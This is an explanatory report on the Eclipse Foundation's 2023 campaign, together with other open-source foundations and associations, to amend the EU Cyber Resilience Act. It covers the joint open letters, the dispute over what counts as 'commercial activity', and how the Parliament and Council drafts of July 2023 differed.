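# The Eclipse Foundation's work with other open-source organisations on the EU Cyber Resilience Act

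## Why did the Cyber Resilience Act alarm open-source foundations?

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, is a European Union law that sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in September 2022. Some of its sharpest critics came from the open-source software community, whose licences let anyone use, study, change and redistribute the software. Much of that software is hosted by open-source foundations, non-profits that provide projects with governance, legal and technical services. During 2023 a group of these organisations campaigned to change the draft through two open letters and talks with lawmakers. The Eclipse Foundation in Brussels helped organise both letters.

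Eclipse grew out of a programming tool that IBM started in 2001. By early 2023 it hosted more than 400 projects, including the Eclipse IDE, a program for writing code, and software for cars and connected devices. It completed its move to European governance in January 2021, as a Belgian non-profit association with hundreds of business members. In heise Developer's October 2023 interview *Open Source*, executive director Mike Milinkovich said the European base had attracted projects and members and made Eclipse a natural host for work on "digital sovereignty", the EU's wish to depend less on technology from elsewhere. But as a Belgian association Eclipse could not avoid the CRA, whereas an American foundation that disliked the law could, at least in theory, tell Europeans not to use its code. Milinkovich said he would have made the move anyway.

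### What the Commission proposed

The European Commission had serious reasons to propose regulation. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) put the worldwide cost of cybercrime at €5.5 trillion a year by 2021. It attributed this cost to products full of security holes that vendors patched inconsistently, and to buyers who lacked the information to choose safer ones. In one of its examples, attackers used Kaseya's network administration software to break into more than 1,000 companies, forcing a Swedish supermarket chain to close all 500 of its shops.

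Milinkovich told heise Developer that Commission president Ursula von der Leyen had focused on connected devices when she announced the plan in 2021. A year later the plan covered all software, which he thought had surprised industry as much as the open-source community. The European Commission had considered a narrower law that excluded standalone software, but preferred the wider one because only that option covered the whole digital supply chain. Respondents to its public consultation, which drew 176 replies, rated the wider option 4.08 out of 5 for effectiveness. Officials estimated that it could save companies €180 billion to €290 billion a year in incident costs, against total compliance costs of up to about €29 billion.

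The draft applied to "products with digital elements", essentially any hardware or software that connects, even indirectly, to a device or network. Components sold separately also counted. The draft excluded cars and medical devices because they had their own rules. It also excluded most software that runs purely as an online service.

Most duties fell on the manufacturer, which the Commission defined as whoever develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name or trademark, "whether for payment or free of charge". Before release, the manufacturer had to:

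- assess the product's security risks and design it to meet a list of essential requirements, one of which was that it ship without known exploitable vulnerabilities;
- check that components from third parties did not weaken it;
- write technical documentation, including a machine-readable inventory of the software's components, and keep the file for ten years.

After release, the manufacturer had to handle vulnerabilities for five years or for the product's expected lifetime, whichever was shorter. If attackers were exploiting one, the manufacturer had to notify ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, within 24 hours of learning of it.

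The manufacturer also had to demonstrate that the product complied. For most products it could make this assessment itself, but the European Commission proposed stricter rules for a list of "critical" products, such as firewalls and operating systems. Makers of critical products in the lower-risk class I could assess their own products only if they fully applied European standards or equivalent specifications, while makers of class II products always needed an outside auditor. A manufacturer whose product passed would sign a declaration of conformity and affix the CE marking found on toys and phone chargers. For software, the marking could go on the declaration or on the product's website. Breaches of the main duties could bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher.

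None of this was law yet. In the EU, the Commission drafts a law, then the European Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council, which represents the 27 national governments, each work out a position on it. The two have equal standing under the procedure that applied here, according to the European Parliament's summary of the proposal, *Cyber Resilience Act* (2022). They negotiate a common text in closed meetings called trilogues, with the Commission's help, and the law passes once both adopt it. Critics still had time to get the text changed in February 2023, when the Council was discussing the CRA every second Wednesday and Parliament was still sorting out which committees would handle it.

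### The exemption in recital 10

The European Commission put an exemption for open source in recital 10, one of the numbered paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law and explain how to read them. The Commission wrote that, to avoid hampering innovation or research, the regulation should not apply to open-source programs "developed or supplied outside the course of a commercial activity".

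Whether open-source software was covered therefore depended on the word "commercial", and the rest of the recital gave the word a broad meaning. Signs of commercial activity included charging for the software, charging for technical support, running a platform through which the manufacturer earned money from other services, and using personal data for most purposes other than improving the software. The articles did not define the term, but they made clear that supply could be commercial even when it was free of charge.

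Olaf Kolkman of the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, spotted the difficulty within weeks. *The EU's Proposed Cyber Resilience Act Will Damage the Open Source Ecosystem* (Kolkman, 2022) pointed to two non-profits that publish free software for the domain name system, the internet's address book, and also offer support for it. Kolkman could not tell from the proposal whether they would count as commercial, or whether a foundation with sponsors or a lone developer who takes a small fee for adding a feature would. He also worried that code-hosting sites such as GitHub might count as distributors and would then have to check for a CE marking on what their users published.

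The Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, did little to reassure foundations. Under it, a non-profit can carry out commercial activity if it supplies goods in a business-related context, which officials judge case by case from factors such as the regularity of supply, the characteristics of the product and the supplier's intentions. Occasional supply by charities and hobbyists does not normally count. But a large foundation pays staff, often out of fees from corporate members, and many of its contributors write code as part of their jobs at those companies. Recital 10 mentioned none of these arrangements, so a foundation could read it as treating its work as commercial or as non-commercial.

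The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which approves open-source licences, also objected to the drafting. In its submission to the Commission, *What is the Cyber Resilience Act*, OSI asked for the exemption to move from a recital into an article, with "shall" in place of "should", because communities could not safely rely on a recital. It also argued that a longer list of what counts as commercial would not help, because a company may make money from a program whose developers receive none of it. OSI wanted a test based on who deploys the software for trade. Lasota, in *The CRA and the Challenges of Regulating Cybersecurity in Open Environments*, has since attributed the problem to the Commission's failure to properly understand how people produce, distribute and maintain open-source software.

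### Eclipse's two analyses

In the Eclipse Foundation's *European Cyber Resilience Act* (2023), a blog post of 15 January, Milinkovich considered what the draft would mean for the foundation. He assumed that Eclipse was a manufacturer, since it owned its projects' trademarks and marketed their software as its own. He also assumed that it was a commercial one, for reasons that closely match the Blue Guide. He wrote that supply was regular, as the Eclipse IDE had not missed a release date in more than 15 years. He added that the software was as good as commercial products, that the projects meant businesses to adopt it, and that full-time employees of member companies wrote much of it. Milinkovich invited readers to correct his assumptions, but they were hard to fault on the Commission's own criteria.

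The Eclipse Foundation estimated that it made several hundred releases a year, and each would need its own risk assessment, documentation, CE marking and declaration signed by an officer of the foundation. Some requirements also clashed with the way open-source projects work. The draft allowed unfinished software on the market only for a limited testing period, but many Eclipse projects leave their nightly and weekly builds online indefinitely so that testers can trace when a fault appeared. Manufacturers had to be able to tell users about security updates, but most Eclipse projects do not know who their users are. Although the foundation was better placed than most because it had a security team and written procedures, Milinkovich still feared that the obligations would "cripple" it.

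He probably overstated the need for outside audits. He suggested that a few projects, such as the operating system Oniro, might be "highly critical", but the Commission had only reserved the power to create that category and had not put any products in it. He also assumed that every critical product would need an external auditor, although makers of class I products could avoid one by applying European standards. But in early 2023, most Eclipse projects had no such standards to apply.

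Milinkovich's second post, the Eclipse Foundation's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2023), appeared on 23 February and discussed what he called the "social contract" of open source. Developers give their code away for any purpose and in return accept no liability for what others do with it. Every open-source licence contains an "as is" clause to that effect. He thought this was common sense because a company that builds a product on free code has paying customers and should be the one to offer them a warranty.

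Milinkovich also argued on economic grounds that commercial users should bear the compliance burden. An open-source component becomes critical through use, and its authors do not control who uses it. Log4j, a free tool for recording what a program does, did not look like a security risk when its authors released it. It became one because so many products contained it, as the damage from a flaw in it later showed. The companies that use such components also have the money to secure them, while the authors earn nothing from each copy.

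If the law put it on producers, he saw four possible results, all of which he labelled hypothetical:

- Producers outside Europe might forbid the use of their code there, which would cut European firms off from software such as Linux.
- European producers could not escape in that way. Small projects might shut down, and a foundation like Eclipse would need a very large insurance policy.
- The public repositories from which developers download components, such as Maven Central and npm, might block European users.
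- European companies might stop contributing to open-source projects.

The liability argument mixed two bills. The CRA draft imposed duties and fines, while compensation for people harmed by defective products came under the Product Liability Directive, which the Commission was revising at the same time. Milinkovich mentioned the second bill but mostly wrote as though the CRA itself created the liability. The European Commission did connect the two, noting that a manufacturer could be liable for damage if it failed to provide security updates, and that the CRA would make such updates a duty. Kolkman doubted that an "as is" clause in a licence would protect developers from the regulation, since any commercial vendor could then avoid the rules by writing the same clause.

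Milinkovich also corrected his January post, which said the CRA covered products "sold" in Europe rather than "made available" there. Because people download software from everywhere, he concluded that the rules would reach all software worldwide, but this overstated the law's reach. The draft defined making a product available as supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, so the law's reach again depended on the undefined term "commercial activity".

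### The drafters' answer at FOSDEM

Earlier that month, two Commission officials had gone to FOSDEM, a large annual gathering of open-source developers in Brussels, to defend their proposals to the people most worried about them. The programme entry, *How regulating software for the European market could impact FOSS*, lists Benjamin Bögel, from the Commission's department for digital policy, as introducing the CRA and Omar Ennaji, from its industry department, as introducing the liability directive.

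Bögel told the audience that the CRA would probably not affect most of them. He said the Commission had deliberately left out non-commercial open source because regulating people who make no profit from a product would be unfair and might lead them to stop developing it. He knew that many small companies relied on free components. The draft would require companies that build those components into their products to examine them more carefully and tell the maintainers about any vulnerability they found. This was close to what Milinkovich wanted, but there was disagreement over whether the draft exempted foundations.

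Maarten Aertsen of NLnet Labs, one of Kolkman's two non-profits, asked whether the law would cover his organisation, a charity of 15 people, 14 of them engineers or developers. NLnet Labs gives its software away and is funded partly by support contracts with network operators, which recital 10 named as a sign of commercial activity. Bögel could not give a definite answer. He said it would depend on the case, and that merely recovering costs might be different from truly making money. He offered to help clarify the text and promised examples once the law was in force, which would be late for a charity deciding whether to keep selling support.

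He ruled out a blanket exemption for open source because, he argued, makers of proprietary software would publish their code to escape the rules. He also dismissed the fear that foreign developers would withdraw from Europe, arguing that the EU's market was too big to ignore and that very few companies had left over its data protection law, the GDPR. That argument is fair for companies but weaker for volunteers and non-profits. As the Eclipse Foundation pointed out, they earn nothing from European users and so lose no revenue by shutting them out.

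Audience members asked which community organisations the Commission had consulted. Bögel replied that the public consultation had been open to everyone, but conceded that large companies were better able to follow such consultations. Ennaji added that officials know which sector a trade association represents, but when two open-source developers contradict each other, officials cannot tell whose view to treat as the community's. Milinkovich later accepted part of the blame, telling heise Developer that foundations should have been explaining their work to policymakers years before and were now "scrambling to catch up".

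## What did the joint letters of 2023 ask for, and who signed them?

Several of the organisations had made detailed demands together before they wrote an open letter. On 23 January 2023 OpenForum Europe, a Brussels think tank on open-source policy, sent the Commission a submission with the support of the Eclipse Foundation, OSI and three business associations: CNLL from France, the Open Source Business Alliance from Germany, and APELL, a European umbrella body. The submission, *The CRA and Open Source Software* (2023), repeated OSI's request to move the open-source exemption into an article. The organisations also wanted lawmakers to make clear that selling technical support does not make publishing software a commercial act. They objected that the draft would force developers to withdraw versions with known flaws, even though developers need old versions to work out which users need a fix.

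OpenForum Europe suggested four ways to redesign the law. Lawmakers could make compliance an optional seal of quality, exempt open-source software, move the duties from manufacturers and distributors to someone else, or start with a few product categories and add others later. The optional seal was unlikely to succeed because the Commission wanted a minimum level of security for everything on the market. Moving the duties was close to what most of the organisations were asking for by September.

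### The April letter

The open letter of 17 April was much less specific. In the Eclipse Foundation's *Open Letter to the European Commission on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2023), the signatories addressed members of the European Parliament and representatives to the Council, although the title names the Commission. Parliament and Council were the better audience, since they were now amending the draft. The signatories asked them to:

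- recognise what is particular about open-source software and avoid harming it by accident;
- consult the open-source community while the law was still under negotiation;
- allow for the variety of ways in which people develop software in the open;
- set up a permanent channel between the EU institutions and the community for future laws.

Two of these requests are about consultation, and the other two do not identify any clause to change. Neither recital 10 nor the phrase "commercial activity" appears in the letter. The vague wording probably made it easier for trade associations, foundations and a think tank to sign the same letter, but it gave lawmakers nothing to put into an amendment. The signatories did offer to send a delegation immediately.

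The April signatories complained that the community had been "underrepresented" and that the EU was about to regulate most of Europe's software without consulting it in depth. According to the harsher French version that CNLL published, the community had not been consulted at all and was still excluded from the discussions. That goes too far, since six of the April signatories, including CNLL, had sent the January submission. In *The ultimate list of reactions to the Cyber Resilience Act*, the Open Source Initiative counted 131 responses to the published proposal and found that 18 shared its concerns to some degree. The English complaint was easier to defend, because being able to send in comments does not amount to a working relationship with lawmakers.

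The signatories gave no source for the two figures in the letter. They wrote that open source made up more than 70% of the software in products with digital elements in Europe. A press article that Eclipse reposted, *In letter to EU, open source bodies say Cyber Resilience Act could…*, put the share of open-source components in most modern software at 70–90%, so the signatories may have taken the lower end of a common estimate. But that estimate is not specific to products sold in Europe. *OpenInfra Foundation Expresses Concern over Proposed EU Cyber Resilience Act* (Carrez, 2023) restated the signatories' claim as more than 70% of products using open source, a weaker claim because a product may contain only one small open-source component.

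The other figure was an economic impact of "about 100 billion" in Europe. The letter on Eclipse's website gives no currency, but the Eclipse Foundation's press release (2023) gives the figure in euros. It probably comes from a study for the Commission published in 2021. According to APELL's *Europe's Open Source Industry's Statement on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2023), the study found that EU companies invested around €1 billion in open source in 2018 and that this added €65–95 billion to the economy. If this was the source, the signatories rounded up the top of the range. They also wrote that "we represent" the sum, although the study covered open source in the EU as a whole.

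### Who signed in April, and who did not

The list of signatories has thirteen lines, and the press article accordingly counted thirteen organisations. There were only twelve, because the Finnish body COSS appears twice, once as the "Finnish Centre for Open Systems and Solutions" and once as "Open Systems and Solutions". In the PDF of the press release from the Eclipse Foundation (2023), both lines link to the same website. CNLL's French version lists COSS once, and in the Eclipse Foundation's *Open Source and the Cyber Resilience Act*, Eclipse counts itself and eleven others. The twelve were:

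- APELL and four national associations: CNLL (France), ESOP (Portugal), the Open Source Business Alliance (Germany) and COSS (Finland);
- four organisations that look after open-source projects: the Eclipse Foundation, Linux Foundation Europe, OW2 and The Document Foundation, which is behind the office suite LibreOffice;
- OSI, OpenForum Europe and Software Heritage, which archives source code.

The signatories called themselves "leading governance institutions" of the open-source community. That description fits the foundations better than the trade associations, which represent companies and do not run projects. Several well-known foundations did not sign, including the Apache Software Foundation, the Python Software Foundation and OpenInfra.

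Apache, an American non-profit whose volunteers develop a large collection of free software, made its case separately in July. Dirk-Willem van Gulik, its vice president for public affairs, had just met EU policymakers and come away convinced they meant to cover foundations. He therefore wrote in *Save Open Source* that asking for a blanket exception was no longer productive. He mainly objected that the draft was all or nothing, so a foundation in scope would face essentially the same duties as a company selling a finished product to consumers. He thought some of these duties made sense for a foundation, such as handling vulnerabilities well, numbering versions and listing components. Apache already did most of what he considered workable.

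Van Gulik also examined a sentence in the draft by the European Parliament's Committee on Industry, Research and Energy (ITRE), which led on the CRA. The sentence would generally treat a project as commercial if its main contributors worked for companies and either they or their employers controlled which changes went into the code. He gave the example of an airline pilot who writes free software at weekends. If the pilot can approve changes and is one of the main contributors, which is quite possible on a small project, the project could count as commercial although the airline has nothing to do with it. Van Gulik proposed counting only control by the companies themselves, and reported that lawmakers had not taken up such suggestions.

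In September, van Gulik recommended that Apache let OpenForum Europe list it publicly as a supporter, according to the board minutes in the Apache Software Foundation's *Open Forum Europe*.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) did not sign under its own name either, but it belongs to the Linux Foundation, whose European arm signed. OpenSSF had told the Commission that the term "commercial" caused enormous confusion, and asked it to replace "commercial activity" with "paid or monetised product". GitHub wanted a similar change. Under that wording, NLnet Labs would have had a good chance of staying outside the law despite its support contracts. This made OpenSSF's request more useful to lawmakers than anything in the April letter. The Python Software Foundation mainly asked lawmakers to consider the role of neutral non-profits, especially those that run public software repositories.

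### The September letter

By September the Eclipse Foundation had specific requests of its own, and on 21 September, shortly before the trilogues, it published a second letter that it had drafted with help from other organisations. The Eclipse Foundation's *The CRA should support open practices of open source and the development* (2023) puts more weight on small and medium-sized firms. The signatories warned that the law would leave these firms with fewer open-source projects to use, give large corporations more control over the remaining projects, and make products less secure. The warning applied to the Commission's proposal and Parliament's position, but not to the Council's. The signatories welcomed one change by the co-legislators, a duty on manufacturers to report vulnerabilities to whoever maintains the open-source software.

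The most important request was that, if the law covered software governed by a non-profit, only the companies that supplied it commercially should be legally responsible for it, not the non-profit. Eclipse was no longer asking lawmakers to declare its software non-commercial, and could accept that the CRA covered it as long as someone else was the manufacturer. This followed from Milinkovich's argument in February that the companies with paying customers should bear the burden. But the signatories did not define "commercial activity", which left open where a company's responsibility would begin.

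The signatories also wanted lawmakers to recognise that non-profits acting as neutral ground "may accept" the role of coordinating compliance work with companies. The wording leaves the choice to the non-profit, so a volunteer group could decline. Eclipse was well placed to take on the role because its members already worked together on shared code and it had security staff.

The last request was to let the community reuse the CE marking and other compliance work that companies had done. Many companies build the same component into their products, and without reuse each might have to repeat the same checks. Reuse would probably help less than the signatories hoped because, as van Gulik pointed out in his July post, the final manufacturer has to show that a product is secure for a particular purpose and customer, and a component's developers usually know neither. Companies could probably share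 component lists and test results, but each would still have to do much of its own risk assessment.

The signatories of the September letter are harder to identify than those in April because the text on Eclipse's website has a heading for signatories but no names beneath it. KDE, a community that makes a desktop environment for Linux, was one of them. De Groot (2023), in *Open letter to CRA*, told KDE's promotion team that its board had signed, and forwarded an email in which Eclipse's Enzo Ribagnac said the letter aimed to ensure that "foundations have a voice". The Eclipse Foundation (2023) confirmed five days later that it had signed too. Milinkovich, in *Cyber Resilience Act Open Letter*, an undated message that appears to refer to the September letter, told Eclipse's members that "12 organisations with the Eclipse Foundation" had drafted and signed it, which could mean twelve or thirteen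 signatories. These accounts do not identify the others, and it would be unsafe to assume that the April group signed again.

### What the allies wanted

The organisations agreed that a company selling a product should answer for its security. They disagreed about how to describe everyone else.

The Open Source Initiative did not want a general exclusion for open source. Its policy director, Simon Phipps, wrote in *Diverse Open Source uses highlight need for precision in Cyber Resilience Act* that this would let companies pass off products as open source to escape the rules. Bögel had given the same reason at FOSDEM for refusing such an exclusion. Phipps wanted lawmakers to treat development in public like development inside a company, which the CRA did not regulate until the product reached the market. Only those who profited directly from deploying the software would then be responsible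 for the CE marking. OW2 endorsed this position in full and said it had no other requirements.

Phipps was also sceptical of attempts to define commercial activity. Companies sell open-source software, host it, support it, use it to cut costs or give it away to weaken a competitor, and he expected any definition to suit some of these models and work badly for others. He added that many policymakers thought of open source as components looked after by foundations like Eclipse, and overlooked hobbyists, researchers and small European firms such as XWiki and Open-Xchange. The September letter, published two and a half weeks later, has a similar gap. It expresses concern about small firms, but its request on legal responsibility covers only software that a non-profit governs, so a small company publishing its own program would gain nothing from that request.

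APELL, which represents 643 open-source companies through its member associations, spoke for those firms. It accepted that suppliers who aim to make a profit belonged within the law. But its statement of 14 September, of which APELL (2023) had issued an earlier version on 5 September, contains a clause-by-clause critique of the ITRE text. It asked lawmakers to delete:

- a passage that treated software as commercial if a single organisation developed it and earned money from related business, since this describes many small firms, while APELL expected large ones to get around it through subsidiaries;
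- the sentence about employed developers that van Gulik had criticised;
- a rule that regular donations from companies could make a project commercial, because stable projects depend on exactly this kind of income;
- the word "most" in an exemption for "most" package managers, such as npm, because nobody could tell which ones it left out.

APELL generally preferred the Council's text, in which national governments proposed to disregard how a product was developed or who had funded it. This would have helped small firms by ensuring that they could not lose the exemption merely because their own staff wrote the code. It would not have helped small firms that charged for their products, and APELL did not ask for it to do so. APELL also wanted clarity on whether the act covered firms that only provide services around open-source software.

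Linux Foundation Europe ran its own campaign under the hashtag #FixTheCRA, while Eclipse used #ModifyTheCRA. In the week of the April letter, Linux Foundation Europe's general manager, Gabriele Columbro, recommended the American approach to regulating open source, as reported in ITPro's *EU's Cyber Resilience Act would benefit from US' open source approach* (2023). Boehm (2023) gave the foundation's fullest statement in *Will the Cyber Resilience Act help the European ICT sector compete?*, demanding that each manufacturer be responsible only for the use it intends for its product, and that releasing open-source software never create obligations towards unknown users.

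Boehm argued that the people best able to fix a flaw often work for the companies that use the code. The best developers of Linux drivers for graphics chips, for instance, work for chip makers, which have hardware specifications nobody else can see. Foundations could not take their place. The Linux Foundation's 2022 budget of $243.57 million averaged about $250,000 for each of its more than 950 projects, and donors had tied much of the money to particular projects.

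Boehm went further than the September letter. Eclipse and its co-signatories could accept their software being in scope, but Boehm did not want a release to count as making a product available at all. Under his proposed test, publishing software is separate from any services a company sells if people can use, change and pass on the software without dealing with that company. Every open-source licence meets this test, so a large company could give its main product away, earn its money from support contracts and treat the release as not covered by the law. The Commission wrote recital 10 to catch this kind of case. OSI's test deals with it better because it depends on who profits from deployment.

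### Letters on narrower subjects

Drupal, Joomla, TYPO3 and WordPress, four projects that make free software for running websites, wrote to EU legislators on 25 July. In TYPO3's *Open Letter on the Significance of Free and Open Source Software* (2023), they said that their software ran more than half of all European websites. They asked for a clearer exemption and, like OpenForum Europe in January, for technical support not to count as commercial activity. They also announced plans for a seminar in Brussels to explain how their communities work. Their objection to a ban on unfinished software was inaccurate, because the draft allowed such software for a limited testing period. They had a stronger point about legal responsibility, which is hard to assign when thousands of people have contributed to a program over two decades.

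The rule on reporting vulnerabilities produced a different alliance. On 15 June, European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil-liberties groups, published *Make vulnerability disclosure in the Cyber Resilience Act more secure, not less* (2023), a letter with eleven signatories, including OSI and the Eclipse Foundation. The signatories warned that dozens of government agencies could end up with a live database of unfixed flaws, which spies might exploit or criminals might steal. They mistakenly counted the 24-hour reporting deadline from the moment of exploitation instead of from when the manufacturer learned of it. This does not weaken their main point, since a fix often takes longer than a day either way.

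The signatories asked lawmakers to keep technical details out of the reports, ban agencies from using the information for surveillance or attacks, and restrict access to it. They also wanted protection for researchers who look for flaws in good faith. They said manufacturers should have reasonable time, typically 90 days, to fix a flaw before giving governments the details, unless users had been harmed or there had been a serious incident. In the Open Source Initiative's *OSI calls for revision of disclosure rules in CRA*, Phipps backed the CRA's aim but repeated that its drafters had not adequately consulted open-source projects.

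Van Gulik thought the deadline might even encourage projects to avoid learning about attacks so that they had nothing to report, or to publish a flaw just before the deadline, when there was still no fix. Boehm was less worried, and expected confidentiality rules and time for repairs to solve the problem. Cybersecurity specialists and former government officials later sent a separate letter against the same rule, according to Security Boulevard's *Cybersecurity and Open Source Experts Up In Arms About the CRA*. Their objection applied to proprietary software as much as to open source.

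## How did the coalition engage Parliament and Council before and during the trilogues?

On 25 April 2023, eight days after the first open letter, ITRE debated a draft report on the CRA by Nicola Danti, an Italian liberal. Danti was the rapporteur, the member who drafts Parliament's position and negotiates on its behalf. According to Agence Europe's *Cyber Resilience Act, 'Danti' report seeks to avoid placing too much responsibility*, he wanted to limit the burden on open-source developers. This was encouraging for developers, but it did not settle how the CRA would treat the foundations that publish their code.

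National governments had been working on the proposal for longer. A Council working party first discussed it in September 2022, six days after the Commission adopted it. Under the Swedish presidency, which ended in June 2023, the working party held eleven meetings on the CRA and produced four compromise texts, according to the Council's negotiating mandate of 13 July. The Spanish presidency that followed issued another on 3 July. Anyone who wanted to influence the law had to follow both Parliament's and the Council's drafts, and the Council marked its July text for limited circulation.

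### OpenForum Europe's calls

OpenForum Europe organised much of this tracking. The Drupal Association's *Update on Drupal's response to the EU's proposed Cyber Resilience Act*, an undated post, describes weekly calls that the think tank hosted for leaders of open-source projects, who went through pieces of draft text and sent back detailed comments. According to the Open Source Initiative's *The European regulators listened to the Open Source communities!*, the group met regularly to track its progress in explaining the issues, and many members travelled to meet people in person. OSI added that developers and foundations could not sustain this much work.

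In *Good News on the Cyber Resilience Act*, a December 2023 Eclipse Foundation post, Milinkovich gave particular credit to Ciarán O'Riordan, a senior policy adviser at OpenForum Europe, for coordinating the community's input throughout the discussions. He also thanked four Eclipse colleagues, including Enzo Ribagnac, who had circulated the September letter.

Lawmakers had practical reasons to welcome a coordinator. In FOSDEM's *FOSS policy engagement panel* (2024), a participant who worked in the European Parliament advised open-source groups to get organised, send their input in time and offer a single point of contact. They wanted legal and technical expertise on specific points more than campaigning. OpenForum Europe could provide this because it knew the procedure and the people on its calls knew the software. But the accounts of the calls leave out when they began and who attended, so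 it is hard to tell how far the group had formed by April.

### The meeting of 7 July

Apache had its first meaningful conversation with lawmakers on 7 July, less than two weeks before the committee vote. OpenSSL, the project behind a widely used encryption library, also took part. Van Gulik wrote in his July post that officials from the Commission's digital department and Parliament's rapporteurs had explained the policy to Apache. They said they understood how much the software industry relied on open source and did not want to damage it, but they still meant the Act to cover foundations and gave an economic reason.

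Open-source code often makes up 95% or more of a small European firm's product, and the firm is answerable for all of it. The officials assumed compliance would add about 25% to development costs, a figure that van Gulik traced to similar rules for medical devices and to the CRA's impact assessment. Suppose the whole product took 100 units of work to write, of which the firm did five. Compliance for the whole product would then take 25 units of work, five times the firm's own engineering effort. If the open-source parts arrived with their compliance work done, the firm would only have to handle compliance for its own five units, which would take 1.25 units of work.

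The calculation assumes that costs grow in line with the amount of code. It also assumes that a component's certification carries over to the product, which van Gulik disputed. Even if both assumptions hold, somebody still has to do the remaining 23.75 units of work. Van Gulik could not see who at Apache would do it, since the foundation's developers are volunteers.

Still, the officials were right that duplicated checking was a problem, and the September letter was meant to help reduce it. In October Milinkovich told heise Developer that companies should do as much of the compliance work as possible with Eclipse, inside the projects. He wanted them to share the work voluntarily, whereas the officials wanted to place a legal duty on the foundation.

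Van Gulik also reported that the only exceptions were for pure hobbyists, code that nobody uses in real life, and services such as mirrors and package repositories. He said the law would presume commercial intent wherever a business used the software. Neither text that Parliament and the Council adopted later that month contains such a presumption. He may have been describing what the officials hoped to achieve, or drawing a conclusion from what they said.

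### The two texts of July 2023

ITRE's members held a political meeting on the compromise text on 5 July. Agence Europe's *Cyber Resilience Act, MEPs fine-tune their position ahead of vote* reported that the text would exclude open-source software as long as it was not used for commercial purposes. That summary made the exclusion sound narrower than it was, because the exclusion depended on how someone supplied the software, not on how others used it. The committee approved its report on 19 July by 61 votes to one, with ten abstentions. The Council agreed its position on the same day, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament and EU Council ready to start interinstitutional negotiations*. DevClass reported that the Council's decision authorised the Spanish presidency to negotiate.

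Both institutions kept "commercial activity" as the test but applied it differently. Under the European Parliament's report (2023), authorities would assess each open-source product separately, considering both its development and its supply. Full decentralisation, with no single commercial entity controlling what went into the code, would be a sign that a project was non-commercial. Under the sentence van Gulik had criticised, a project that company staff mainly wrote and controlled "should generally be considered to be of a commercial nature". Accepting donations without seeking a profit would not be commercial, "unless such donations are made by commercial entities and are recurring in nature".

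Under the Council's text, only the supply of the software determined whether it was commercial; the circumstances of development and "how the development has been financed should not be taken into account". The Council kept the Commission's signs of commercial supply but narrowed the ones on personal data and support. Personal data now counted only if users had to provide it to use the software.

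The two texts were similar on support contracts. Under both, charging only enough to recover actual costs was not a commercial activity, which answered part of the question that Aertsen of NLnet Labs had put to Bögel at FOSDEM in February. It remained unclear whether a charity could count the salaries of engineers who write its free software as a cost of support.

Another text before Parliament was much closer to the Council's. On 30 June its Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO) adopted an opinion on the CRA with the same sentence about development and financing. IMCO added that neither developing open-source components collaboratively nor putting them in open repositories should count as placing them on the market. Whoever sold the final product would be responsible for the components inside it. On the day of the vote, the Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE,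 2023), a non-profit that campaigns for users' control over software, noted that IMCO had backed its demand to protect developers and that ITRE had not gone as far.

ITRE was free to reject IMCO's wording because the articles for which IMCO shared responsibility did not include those on the law's scope and definitions. The matching sentences suggest that people in Parliament and the Council were reading each other's drafts. Outsiders were reading them too. RIPE NCC, which allocates internet addresses in Europe, urged both committees to adopt wording for recital 10 from a compromise by the Council presidency. This may have helped bring the Council's approach to Parliament, although IMCO could also have taken the sentence directly from a government.

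### One library under both texts

Much depended on the choice, as a hypothetical but typical case shows. Suppose a foundation publishes a library for reading image files. Engineers at three companies write most of the code and decide which changes to accept, but no single company controls the project. The companies donate to the foundation every year. The foundation charges nothing for the library, sells no support and collects no personal data.

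| Fact about the library | Parliament's text | Council's text |
|---|---|---|
| Company engineers write most of the code and approve changes | Generally commercial | Irrelevant |
| No single company controls the code | Suggests non-commercial | Irrelevant |
| Companies donate every year | Suggests commercial | Irrelevant |
| The foundation earns nothing from supplying it | No sign of commercial supply | No sign of commercial supply |
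| Likely result | Covered | Not covered |

Parliament's tests give conflicting answers. Shared control is only "an indication" that the library is non-commercial, while under the sentence about company employees it would "generally" be commercial. The annual donations also suggest that it is commercial, so the library would probably be covered. The engineers would have no duties as individual contributors, because Parliament exempted them. The foundation would be the obvious manufacturer, because it publishes the library under its own name.

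Under the Council's text, the foundation would have no such duties unless it later began to sell support at a profit. If a company sold a photo app containing the library, both texts would make the company responsible for the security of the whole app. Parliament would also expect the company to tell the library's developers about any flaw it found and, where applicable, give them the fix.

Parliament's test for whether the CRA covered an open-source project concerned the project's main contributors, so a large volunteer project could have had a few company employees without meeting it. Some critics described the text as broader than this. Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, warned that the CRA would apply to projects with corporate developers among their contributors. Van Gulik wrote that a single company employee with the right to approve changes would be enough. The limit to main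 contributors would not have helped Eclipse much, since employees of its member companies write a large share of its code.

After the committee vote, Amanda Brock, head of the British open-source association OpenUK, complained in FOSS Force's *Bad News for Open Source* that lawmakers kept making exceptions for small and medium-sized firms but not for foundations. This was because the officials, as they argued on 7 July, regarded small firms as the users who needed help and foundations as the suppliers who could provide it.

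### Two readings of the Council's text

Apache and Eclipse disagreed about whether the Council's version would protect them. In July van Gulik wrote that the definitions in both the Council's and ITRE's documents covered Apache, its volunteer developers and everything it released. He considered the Council's text only "a bit better". In October Milinkovich told heise Developer that the Commission's, Parliament's and the Council's versions were "significantly different". He said open source would be "mostly okay" under the Council's version, apart from a few imperfections, but that either of the others would do serious harm.

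Van Gulik and Milinkovich may not have read the same draft. Van Gulik wrote between 7 and 19 July and relied on leaked documents. The sentence he quoted from ITRE's text matches the adopted report word for word, so he had an accurate copy of that part. He did not say which Council draft he had seen. On 10 July the working party discussed Spain's compromise of 3 July and agreed to further amendments, and the version of 13 July then went to the governments' ambassadors. His copy could have been any of these, or an earlier Swedish one. Milinkovich spoke three months after the Council had settled its position and was presumably referring to the final text.

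Van Gulik and Milinkovich may have read different drafts, or van Gulik may have read the Council's text in the light of what people from the Commission and Parliament had told Apache, which was that they intended to cover foundations. Neither institution had written the Council's text. Milinkovich had the better argument on the wording of 13 July, because Apache gives its software away and the Council told authorities to disregard who had funded or written it. A foundation that sold services around its software would have had more reason to worry.

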